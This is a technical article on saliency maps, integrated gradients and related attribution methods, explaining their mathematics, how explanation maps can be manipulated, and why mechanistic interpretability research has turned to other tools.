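# Saliency Maps, Integrated Gradients and Attention Rollout, and Their Decline in Mechanistic Interpretability

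## What attribution methods measure, and what counts as a mechanism

Attribution methods score how much each part of an input mattered to a neural network's output. For an image the parts are usually pixels, and for a text they are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A saliency map shows the scores as a heat map laid over the input. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) recounts that these maps were still the main product of interpretability research in 2020, when most of that research concerned image classifiers. Researchers who want to know the internal steps by which a network arrives at its output have since mostly turned to other tools. Their reasons depend on what an attribution score measures and what they would accept as a description of a mechanism.

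### One score for each part of the input

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, trained an image classifier on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. For each photograph, the network produces 1,000 raw scores, or logits, one per class, which a final softmax step turns into probabilities. Computing an attribution requires first choosing one of these outputs, such as the logit for "dog". Simonyan and colleagues preferred the logit to the probability because the probability of a class can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. An input attribution for the "dog" logit assigns one number to each pixel, so an image 100 pixels square gets 10,000 numbers.

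Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trained a small sentence classifier on a narrower task. It receives a sentence up to the verb and predicts with 96% accuracy whether the verb should be singular or plural. For "the key to the cabinets", the answer is singular because the subject is "key"; the plural "cabinets" is a distractor. An attribution for this example assigns a number to each of the five words. Abnar and Zuidema chose the task because there is a clear hypothesis about which word the model needs. But the trained network may not rely on that word, so a method that always highlighted the grammatical subject would look good on this task without measuring anything about the network.

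A model does not determine which list of attribution scores is correct. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that each feature has an unknown score, but there is only one prediction to derive all the scores from, so infinitely many lists fit. Each method produces a single list by adding assumptions about what importance means.

### Gradients and flat regions

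Many of those methods start from the gradient, the change in an output per small change in an input. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the "dog" logit by 0.03, the gradient at that pixel is about 3. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the gradients for all pixels in one backward pass through the network, so computing them takes little time.

In a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, the gradient at a pixel is simply its weight and is the same for every image. A deep network is not linear. Simonyan and colleagues therefore approximated the class score $S_c$ near a particular image $I_0$ by a linear function,

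$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0},$$

and took the size of each entry of $w$ as the importance of the matching pixel. The approximation holds only close to $I_0$.

How badly the gradient can fail further from the input depends on the units inside the network. A common unit, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Its slope is one when it is on and zero when it is off, so the network's output can be flat over stretches of input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. This function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays there. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the output is 1 higher than at $x = 0$. This is called saturation, where a feature matters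 but the gradient at the input is zero or close to it.

### Inside a transformer

Words cannot change by small amounts, so gradients cannot be computed for them directly. Networks that handle text first turn each token into an embedding, a vector of numbers (128 in Abnar and Zuidema's classifier), and gradients are computed with respect to those numbers. A further rule has to combine a token's 128 gradients into one score.

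The sentence classifier is a transformer, the architecture of most current language models. The classifier keeps one vector for each token position and updates these vectors in six layers, each with an attention block and an MLP block. In the attention block, eight attention heads work in parallel. For each position, a head computes attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and uses them to mix information from other positions into the current one. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, also called the feed-forward block, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Residual connections add each block's input to its output, so each block updates the running vector rather than replacing it. Normalisation steps rescale the vectors to a standard mean and spread. Because the rescaling depends on the whole vector, the effect of any one part depends on the rest.

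Abnar and Zuidema's classifier adds an extra token, CLS, to each sentence and feeds its final vector to the output step. "Key" can affect the answer only if information travels from its position to the CLS position through attention, because no other part of a transformer moves information between positions. That information can take many routes. A few layers up, the vector at "cabinets" may also carry information about "key", so a large attention weight on that position no longer identifies "cabinets" as the source of the information. The attention weights in this classifier were also almost uniform above the third layer.

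### Three questions behind one heat map

If a heat map highlights the word "key", that could mean three things. The output may be sensitive to "key", so a small change in its embedding would change the logit. "Key" may have contributed to the logit, compared with an input without it. Or replacing "key" with a particular word, such as "keys", would change the logit.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use a model of two investments to separate sensitivity from contribution. Capital after ten years is $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, and the investor has put \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar would add far more to the final capital if put into the second. Yet the first investment contributed \$105,000 and the second only \$10,000.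 The plain gradient is therefore useful for deciding where to put the next dollar, but not for finding out how much each investment contributed. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) reports the same mismatch in a regression example. The gradient, and a variant that averages it over noisy copies of the input, consistently gave the linear terms a relevance of about one, which is their slope and not their effect on the particular prediction.

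In a linear model, deleting a feature removes exactly its contribution to the output, but this does not generally hold in non-linear models. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the smaller of two numbers, with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$, and zero representing absence. Slightly increasing $x_2$ does not change the output. Setting either number to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, so deletion credits each with 1, and the credits add up to twice the output. Integrated gradients, the method Sundararajan and colleagues propose, gives all the credit to $x_1$. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages a feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added, gives each a half. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring one of these last two results is somewhat subjective.

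The problem extends beyond this one function. Ancona and colleagues proved that, for the five methods they compared, the scores match the effect of deleting features in groups of every size only when the model behaves linearly, because one number per feature cannot represent interactions. When they gave a handwritten zero to a digit-recognition network, integrated gradients put high scores on the empty centre of the digit, while occluding one pixel at a time did not. Deleting pixels in the order of the occlusion scores changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the ranking from integrated gradients had the larger effect. They interpret this as occlusion capturing each pixel in isolation and integrated gradients capturing pixels acting together, which seems right and means that neither map is simply better.

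A question about how the output would change must also specify the change to the input. In the saturated example above, moving $x$ from 2 to 1.5 has no effect, and moving it to 0.5 halves the output. For images, the usual change is to cover part of the image with a grey patch. Ancona and colleagues got different maps from patches of different sizes, and the maps focused on the main subject only when the patches were large. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that the score may also drop simply because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data. Measuring contribution similarly requires choosing a baseline, the input that represents absence. Common choices are a black image for image models and an all-zero embedding for text models.

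### Faithfulness and plausibility

A map can be wrong about any of these questions and still look convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, from plausibility, how convincing people find it. Their worst case is a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a persuasive explanation that does not match what the model did.

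They argue that human judgement has no place in testing faithfulness, because people who could tell whether a map was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the map. The argument also rules out some tests that look objective, such as measuring how much of the attribution falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. Sundararajan and colleagues point to a photograph of a butterfly in which their method also marked the leaf, which may well have helped the classifier as context but would count as an error under this test.

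A map can also help its users without showing how the model reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model and would do better at their task, even though the scores in the maps had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to fail somewhere because it is an approximation and loses information, so they propose measuring degrees of faithfulness instead of giving a yes or no. Researchers can't directly observe a model's reasoning to compare it with an attribution map. They use proxies instead, which are based on different assumptions and can give conflicting results across tasks and models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation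 problem.

### A working definition of a mechanism

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. What counts as a mechanism is less settled. In the strict sense that Saphra and Wiegreffe describe, a mechanism is causal and lies between input and output. It is a function that turns some variables inside the model into others. Their example is a language model that reads "ABABA" and predicts "B". The explanation is a set of attention heads, some of which locate an earlier "A" while others use the token after it. A heat map over the five letters might correctly mark an earlier "B" as important without identifying those heads.

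Other definitions add requirements. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) asks for internal variables and causal pathways that researchers can locate in the model, use to predict its behaviour on new examples, and test by intervening. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) require an explanation to concern the network itself, refer to real entities in it, be falsifiable and trace a causal process. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) specifies this process as a continuous chain of steps rather than a statistical correlation. Some researchers also require the complete path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that this would disqualify the "ABABA" explanation, which leaves out how the model recognises a repeating pattern.

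Many papers use "mechanistic" more loosely, for any inspection of a model's internals. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) defines an internal mechanism causally, but some of the techniques it includes only observe activations. The causal definition is more useful for judging attribution maps. Under it, a mechanism is an account of which internal components compute what, and interventions on those components can confirm or refute the account. For "the key to the cabinets", such an account would name the heads that carry the subject's grammatical number to the CLS position. It would also predict that giving those heads the values they take on "the keys to the cabinets" changes the answer from singular to plural.

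By this standard, a causal test that changes only the input is not enough. Occluding a word is an intervention, but Saphra and Wiegreffe exclude experiments that compare inputs with outputs and never examine the representations in between. According to *Week 7*, a set of course notes from Bau Lab, input attribution identifies what the model used but not how it processed it. Attribution methods can also score a model's internal parts. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, define component attribution as scoring neurons, heads or layers by their effect on an output, and show that it uses much the same techniques as input attribution. Researchers can use a high score to decide which head to study, but they need further work to find out what it computes.

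### The methods from 2013 to 2020

Researchers were using gradients to explain simpler classifiers by 2010. Interest surged after 2012, when the deep network AlexNet won the ImageNet object recognition contest by a wide margin. Bau (2024) observes in *Salience Maps* that researchers then had a model whose computations were long and whose inputs, single pixels, meant little on their own.

| Year | Method | How it scores the input |
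|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Gradient saliency | Size of the gradient of the class score at each pixel |
| 2014 | Occlusion | Drop in the output when a grey square covers each region |
| 2014 | Guided backpropagation | Gradient with negative signals removed at each ReLU |
| 2015 | Layer-wise relevance propagation | Output score passed back and divided up, layer by layer |
| 2016 | LIME | Weights of a simple linear model fitted around the input |
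| 2016 | Grad-CAM | Activation maps of a late layer, weighted by their gradients |
| 2017 | Integrated gradients | Gradients accumulated between a baseline and the input |
| 2017 | SmoothGrad | Gradient averaged over noisy copies of the input |
| 2017 | SHAP | Approximate Shapley values |
| 2020 | Attention rollout | Attention weights multiplied through the layers |

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues published tests that several popular saliency methods failed. In 2019, language researchers began to dispute in print whether attention weights explain a prediction. Attention rollout was partly a response to that dispute, and it appeared in the same year as the first Circuits essay, in which Chris Olah and colleagues set out to explain neurons through the weights that connect them.

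## Gradient saliency maps and their variants

Gradient saliency, the oldest of these methods, needs one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. Simonyan and colleagues run a photograph through their classifier, choose a class (for their published maps, the one with the highest score) and backpropagate from its logit. The network's weights stay fixed, and the backward pass continues down to the pixels. A colour photograph has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, so this produces three derivatives per pixel. Simonyan and colleagues drop the signs and keep the largest:

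$$M_{ij} = \max_{k \in \{R,G,B\}} \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijk}} \right|$$

A pixel with derivatives of 0.2, −0.9 and 0.4 gets a score of 0.9. The heat map shows each pixel's score as brightness. Because the scores omit the derivatives' signs, a viewer can't tell whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the logit.

Simonyan and colleagues used the maps to find objects. They treated the 5% of pixels with the highest saliency as probable object and the 30% with the lowest as background, gave both to an algorithm that segments images by colour, and drew a box around the result. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, this method had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on the locations of objects. Their own network was trained only on class labels, so its gradients contain some information about where the object is. This result doesn't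 establish whether the gradients also show which pixels the network relied on.

### Where the gradient vanishes

In a linear model, the gradient equals the weights. A ReLU network is only piecewise linear. The image determines which ReLUs are active, and the gradient at a pixel is the sum of the products of the weights along every path from that pixel to the logit that passes only through active ReLUs. This gradient describes the network exactly until a change in the image switches a ReLU on or off, after which it no longer applies.

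The saturated function from the previous section, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, shows how this happens. At $x = 2$ the ReLU receives $1 - x = -1$ and is off. The backward pass multiplies the incoming derivative of −1 by zero, so the gradient at $x$ is zero and a heat map would show $x$ as black. If a dog's ears alone had saturated such a unit, they would get no score through it. Integrated gradients, the subject of the next section, addresses this by adding up the gradients along the path from a baseline to the input.

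### Multiplying by the input, and averaging over noise

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, which turns a sensitivity into something closer to a contribution. It gives the correct amounts in the example of the two investments, but it doesn't help with saturation, since $2 \times 0$ is still 0.

Multiplying the gradient by the input also makes the scores depend on how the image is encoded. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that classify handwritten digits identically. One takes pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0, with the constants in its first layer adjusted to cancel the difference. The two networks have the same gradient maps, but their maps from gradient times input differ. If a pixel's derivative is $w$ in both networks, an empty pixel scores 0 and a fully inked one scores $w$ with the first encoding,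 but they score $-w$ and 0 with the second. The method therefore treats whichever colour is encoded as zero as the absence of information, and a user may never notice having chosen that baseline.

SmoothGrad addresses another complaint, which is that plain gradient maps look like static. It adds random noise to the image many times, computes a gradient map for each copy and averages them:

$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \nabla S_c(x + \epsilon_n), \qquad \epsilon_n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

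*SmoothGrad* (2017) reports that the same averaging also makes maps from integrated gradients and guided backpropagation more coherent, and that adding noise during training has a similar effect that combines with the effect of averaging. For the saturated function at $x = 2$, noise with standard deviation $\sigma = 1$ puts about 16% of the samples below $x = 1$, where the gradient is 1, so SmoothGrad returns about 0.16. With much less noise, it returns almost zero. The score therefore depends on $\sigma$, which the user chooses and which is not a property of the model.

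The noisy copies can contain pixel values that the network never trained on. For example, adding noise to an almost white pixel can push it beyond the brightest value an image can have. *AdaptGrad* (2024) calls the resulting error inherent noise because taking more samples does not remove it. In the paper's experiment, the share of this noise was as high as 12.6%. The proposed method adapts the sampling to reduce it.

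### Different rules at the ReLU

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced DeconvNet to show which input patterns excite a given feature map inside an image classifier. DeconvNet takes one activation, sets the others in that layer to zero and runs the signal backwards through the network. At max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small window, it sends the signal back to the position that value came from. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this procedure matches ordinary backpropagation except at the ReLUs. There, backpropagation blocks the signal where the ReLU's output was zero in the forward pass, while DeconvNet blocks it wherever the backward signal is negative, regardless of the forward pass.

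Guided backpropagation applies both rules. According to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021), the idea was to keep out negative gradients, which come from parts of the image that would lower the activation under study. The four possible cases at a ReLU look like this:

| Input to the ReLU | Gradient arriving from above | Plain gradient passes down | DeconvNet passes down | Guided backpropagation passes down |
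|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation gives by far the sharpest pictures of the three, with clean outlines of the object. But it no longer computes a derivative, and Wang and colleagues point out that neither it nor DeconvNet can identify evidence against a class.

### Why guided backpropagation redraws the picture

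Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, asked why the sharper pictures hardly changed with the chosen class. They analysed a small, untrained convolutional network with random weights, which applies a set of filters to small patches of the image. They proved that, with enough filters, guided backpropagation returns approximately the input image, whichever logit it starts from. The plain gradient returns random noise.

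The proof relies on averaging filters. A random filter activates its ReLU only if its dot product with the image patch is positive, so every active filter points at least slightly in the patch's direction. When many active filters are averaged, their components in other directions cancel, leaving the patch. The backward pass multiplies each active filter by the gradient from the layer above. In guided backpropagation these multipliers are never negative, so averaging still recovers the patch, and the patches together reproduce the image. In the plain gradient the multipliers are negative as often as positive, so the sum is noise. DeconvNet also produces noise in this simple network because it doesn't account for which filters were active. Adding a max-pooling layer restores that information, since pooling usually selects active filters, and DeconvNet then reproduces the image too.

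Small patches reduce the number of filters needed. For filters covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that around a thousand are enough for an error below 0.1. A fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units produced only noise. Even one with 70,000 units, using a shrunken image, produced a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

Trained networks are harder to analyse, so Nie and colleagues relied on approximations and experiments on VGG-16, a widely used image classifier. Its trained filters don't respond to some patches, such as those without edges, so guided backpropagation recovers only part of the image. In the clearest test, they kept the trained convolutional layers but randomised the fully connected layers above them, and the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same. Those upper layers turn visual features into class scores,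 so the map can't depend much on how the network distinguishes classes. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly until VGG-16 classified it as a busby (a fur hat). This changed the plain gradient map a great deal but barely changed the guided backpropagation map.

Nie and colleagues conclude that the plain gradient highlights pixels that matter to the chosen class, but this is less well supported than their result about guided backpropagation. Across 10,000 images, gradient maps for two randomly chosen logits differed far more than guided backpropagation maps did, but this was also true of an untrained VGG-16, whose logits do not correspond to any classes. A large difference between two noisy maps shows that the choice of logit affects the map, but the maps could still be uninformative about the class. *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) also cites earlier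 work in which plain gradients tended to be insensitive to the class.

### Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. The output of that layer is a stack of $K$ channels, each a coarse grid $A^k$ that records where in the image one filter responds. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over all $Z$ positions in a channel to get a weight for it, adds up the weighted channels and keeps only the positive values:

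$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha_k A^k \right)$$

If a channel that responds to snouts has a large weight for "dog", the Grad-CAM map highlights the snout. The map shows a smooth patch over the object instead of scattered pixels. Grad-CAM's predecessor, class activation mapping, only worked on networks with a particular pooling layer before the output. Grad-CAM removed that restriction by using gradients as the weights.

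The averaging is harmless at the last convolutional layer of networks such as ResNets, because the next layer averages over positions and the gradient is therefore already the same everywhere. Rebuffi and colleagues found that features in earlier layers are less specific to any class, and that averaging the gradients over positions removes what specificity remains. Grad-CAM maps from these layers were meaningless. Even at the last layer, a map can locate the object without explaining the output, which is why Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, prefer "attribution" to "explanation".

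Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) replaces derivatives with a rule for dividing up a fixed amount. It starts with a quantity of relevance at the chosen output and none at the others. Each unit then hands its relevance down to the units that feed it. There are several versions of the rule. The one that Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, use for most layers divides relevance in proportion to positive contributions:

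$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_{k} x_k w_{kj}^{+}} \, R_j$$

Here $x_i$ is the activation of a lower unit and $w_{ij}^{+}$ is its weight to the upper unit $j$, or zero if that weight is negative. For example, if an upper unit has relevance 10 and two inputs with activations 2 and 1 and weights 1 and 3, the inputs contribute 2 and 3, so they receive relevance 4 and 6. A third input with a negative weight would receive none, whatever its activation.

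The shares that each unit passes down add up to 1, so the total relevance is the same in every layer, and the pixel scores add up to the amount at the output. This is LRP's conservation rule. It doesn't determine how relevance is divided among the inputs, because giving both inputs 5 would also conserve the total, so the map depends on the rule chosen for dividing it. One common rule, ε-LRP, counts both positive and negative contributions. Wang and colleagues note that it gives the same scores as gradient times input up to a scaling factor, if one ignores a small term that prevents division by zero. Researchers have since adapted the rules to language models.

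### Adding the same function to every logit

Most of these methods start from a logit, and logits contain something that the prediction does not use. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, take a classifier with logits $f_i(x)$ and add the same function of the input, $g(x)$, to all of them. The softmax step cancels it:

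$$\frac{e^{f_i(x) + g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x) + g(x)}} = \frac{e^{g(x)} e^{f_i(x)}}{e^{g(x)} \sum_j e^{f_j(x)}} = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Adding the same function $g$ of the input image to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but changes the gradient of each logit from $\nabla f_i$ to $\nabla f_i + \nabla g$. For example, logits of 2 for "dog" and 1 for "cat" give probabilities of 73% and 27%, and so do logits of 7 and 6. If $g$ is five times the brightness of the top left pixel, every prediction stays the same, but the derivative of each logit with respect to that pixel goes up by 5. Since $g$ can be any differentiable function, someone could give the classifier almost any gradient map without changing its predictions.

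Lerma and Lucas built such a network. They modified VGG-19, a larger relative of VGG-16, by summing the activations at the top left position of the last pooling layer and adding ten times that sum to every logit. Grad-CAM maps computed from the logits then highlighted the top left corner, whether the class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. Maps computed from the probabilities did not change. Further training would not remove the added term, because the term does not affect the loss and so gets no gradient. Lerma and Lucas infer that a network could also acquire a shift like this by accident.

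One solution is to explain the probability instead of the logit. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) argues that two models that behave identically around an input will then get identical maps. The difference between two logits, such as "dog" minus "cat", would also work, since $g$ cancels. But a probability can rise because other classes become less likely, which is why Simonyan and colleagues chose the logit. The probability also flattens out when the model is confident. Srinivas and Fleuret show that a related quantity, the training loss, has the same weakness. Its gradient is close to zero for confident predictions, so noise can dominate it. Adding a small, rapid ripple $\epsilon \sin(mx)$ to the loss changes its value by at most $\epsilon$ but its slope by up to $m\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the slope can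 change by 10.

Benchmarks do not consistently favour either probabilities or logits as the output to explain. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that Grad-CAM and its relatives did better with probabilities, methods that integrate gradients did better with logits, and results for plain gradient methods fluctuated.

A doctored network shows what is possible, but ordinary networks may behave very differently. The gradient maps of ordinary networks do tend to highlight the object, which is surprising if nothing in training requires it. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this happens because the logits can also serve as a model of what images of each class look like, with $\log p(x \mid \text{class } i)$ equal to $f_i(x)$ plus a constant if all classes are equally common. The gradient of the "dog" logit would then point towards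 images that are more typical of dogs, even though the classifier only has to learn what separates dogs from cats.

To test this, they trained versions of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. One version was trained with a term that pulled its implicit image model towards the real data, another with a term that pushed it away, and a third with a penalty on large gradients. They then replaced each map's lowest-ranked pixels with the average colour and measured how much accuracy fell. It fell least with maps from the first and third versions, and most with maps from the version pushed away from the data.

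In a second experiment, Srinivas and Fleuret used the gradients of all the versions to choose which pixels to delete for the ordinary network. Gradients from the first and third versions worked better than the ordinary network's own. A map can therefore score well on the test without using the model being tested, which is a problem for anyone who wants a map to describe one particular model. The hypothesis about image models has weaker support. The penalty on large gradients worked about as well without any term for matching the data, so smoother gradients might account for much of the improvement. Srinivas and Fleuret leave open why it worked. They advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients for interpretability, or at least to use them only on networks trained in one of these two ways.

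### Changing the map by changing the image

The logit shift requires access to the model. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, changed the image instead. They took 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small classifier, labelled correctly, and compared the maps before and after changes too small to see. They tested the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, an LRP-related method that propagates differences from a reference input. In 300 small steps, they searched for a change that would alter the map as much as possible while keeping every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value and preserving the predicted label. One version of the attack lowered the scores of the pixels that had ranked highest, another shifted the map's centre of mass, and a third drew the scores into a chosen region. For a photograph of a trailer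 truck, the third moved the highlighted area to a cloud above the truck.

Even when Ghorbani and colleagues moved every pixel up or down at random by 8 units (pixel values normally run from 0 to 255), fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 with each of the three methods. However, 1,000 pixels are only about 2% of a typical ImageNet input, and the overall shape of the maps stayed largely intact. The deliberate attacks changed the maps far more by the same measures and also visibly moved them. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

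Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the number of pixels. A small change $\delta$ to the image changes the gradient by about $H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. In a linear model, $H$ is zero, so the map cannot change. The simplest non-linear model applies a curved function to a weighted sum of the inputs. There, an attacker can change every pixel slightly in the direction that most disturbs the map, and the effect grows with the sum of the absolute weights. If the weights are spread evenly and the length of the weight vector is fixed, that sum grows with the square root of the number of inputs. Going from CIFAR-10 images (3,072 values) to ImageNet images (150,528 values) would multiply it by seven. Consistent with this, the maps for CIFAR-10 were harder to disturb in the experiments.

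Dombrowski and colleagues went further and had the map match a picture of their choice. They searched for an altered image $x'$ that minimises

$$\left\| h(x') - h^{t} \right\|^2 + \gamma \left\| f(x') - f(x) \right\|^2$$

where $h$ is the explanation map, $h^t$ the target map and $f$ the vector of network outputs. The first term pulls the map towards the target and the second keeps the outputs in place, with $\gamma$ setting the balance. In one example, the map for a photograph spelled out a sentence saying that the explanation had been manipulated. For each of six methods, including guided backpropagation, LRP and integrated gradients, they ran the search on 100 randomly selected ImageNet images with VGG-16, using the map of another random image as the target. The new maps closely resembled the targets and the images looked the same as before. VGG-16 assigned every image to the same class,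 and the median change in its outputs was around 0.001. Three other network architectures gave comparable results.

The images that give the same output form a surface in the space of possible images, and the gradient is perpendicular to that surface. In a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces joined at sharp kinks. A short step along the surface across a kink changes the gradient's direction but not the output.

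Ghorbani and colleagues do not consider the methods broken. They argue that the gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both the original image and the altered one, and that the two maps differ because this sensitivity differs. This defence holds for anyone who wants to know about sensitivity to infinitesimal changes. But a doctor who uses a map to see which part of a scan led to a diagnosis would reasonably expect the same answer for two scans that look identical and get the same diagnosis.

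A model's owner can also retrain it to make its explanations look innocent. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that this can produce arbitrary maps. Natural photographs occupy a thin surface within the space of possible pixel values. A model's behaviour on photographs fixes its slopes along that surface but does not constrain its slopes in directions that lead off it. The logit shift worked because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged. Here the freedom comes from the data, so computing the maps from probabilities instead of logits would not remove it.

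### Smoother maps and sturdier networks

Dombrowski and colleagues prove that replacing each ReLU with a softplus, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta x})$, limits how much a gradient map can change. The softplus is close to a ReLU when $\beta$ is large and bends more gently when it is small. The largest possible change in the direction of the gradient is proportional to $\beta$. They therefore keep the original network for predictions and use softplus units, with $\beta$ around 1, only when computing the map. This recovered the original maps from manipulated images. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly, but Dombrowski and colleagues found this considerably harder.

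SmoothGrad protected maps about equally well, and the two methods are nearly equivalent for a one-layer network. SmoothGrad requires a backward pass for each noisy copy, typically 10 to 50 in total, while the softplus version requires only one. Smoothing also gives some credit to saturated features. With $\beta = 1$, the derivative of the saturated function at $x = 2$ is 0.27 instead of zero. However, the map then describes the smoothed network rather than the original network that made the prediction.

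The other approach is to train the network to be steadier. Adversarial training adds deliberately altered images to the training data so that small changes no longer flip the prediction. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) reports that the saliency maps of robust networks follow the structures in the image much more closely, however the networks became robust. In *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024), a form of adversarial training made gradient maps significantly harder to manipulate but did little to align them with human attention. On photographs of birds, the top 5% of pixels in the map and the top 5% in a record of where people looked overlapped by 32% to 34%, whatever the strength of the training.

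Neither kind of training helps to explain an existing network, because each produces a new one. Such training can also reduce accuracy. In Srinivas and Fleuret's experiments, the ordinary network classified 78.0% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, compared with 76.6% for the version trained with a penalty on large gradients and 72.2% for the version trained to match its implicit image model to the data.

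## Integrated gradients and the limits of adding up to the output

To deal with saturation, integrated gradients (IG) gathers gradients at every point between a baseline and the input. If $F$ is the chosen output, $x$ the input and $x'$ the baseline, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. If the input is a photograph and the baseline is black, the picture fades in from black. The integral is the average gradient at pixel $i$ along this path, and the factor in front of it is the total change in that pixel's value. For the saturated function from the previous section, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over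 the second. The average is 0.5, so the score is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, which equals the whole change in the output.

In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i) \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

Each point requires one gradient call. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to get within 5% of the integral. They used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because it was highly non-linear.

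The function $F = x_1 x_2$ illustrates the calculation for the input (2, 3) and baseline (0, 0). The gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which equals $3\alpha$ along the path and averages 1.5, so $x_1$ gets $2 \times 1.5 = 3$. The gradient with respect to $x_2$ is $x_1$, which equals $2\alpha$ and averages 1, so $x_2$ gets $3 \times 1 = 3$. The scores add up to the output, 6. Approximating the integral with a 20-point sum gives 3.15 for each feature, which is 5% too high, and a 300-point sum gives 3.01.

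### Why the scores add up

The scores in this example add up to the output because IG satisfies completeness: its scores always sum to $F(x) - F(x')$. To prove it, let $g(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the output at each point of the path. By the chain rule,

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i) \, \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives $g(1) - g(0) = F(x) - F(x')$ on the left and the sum of the IG scores on the right.

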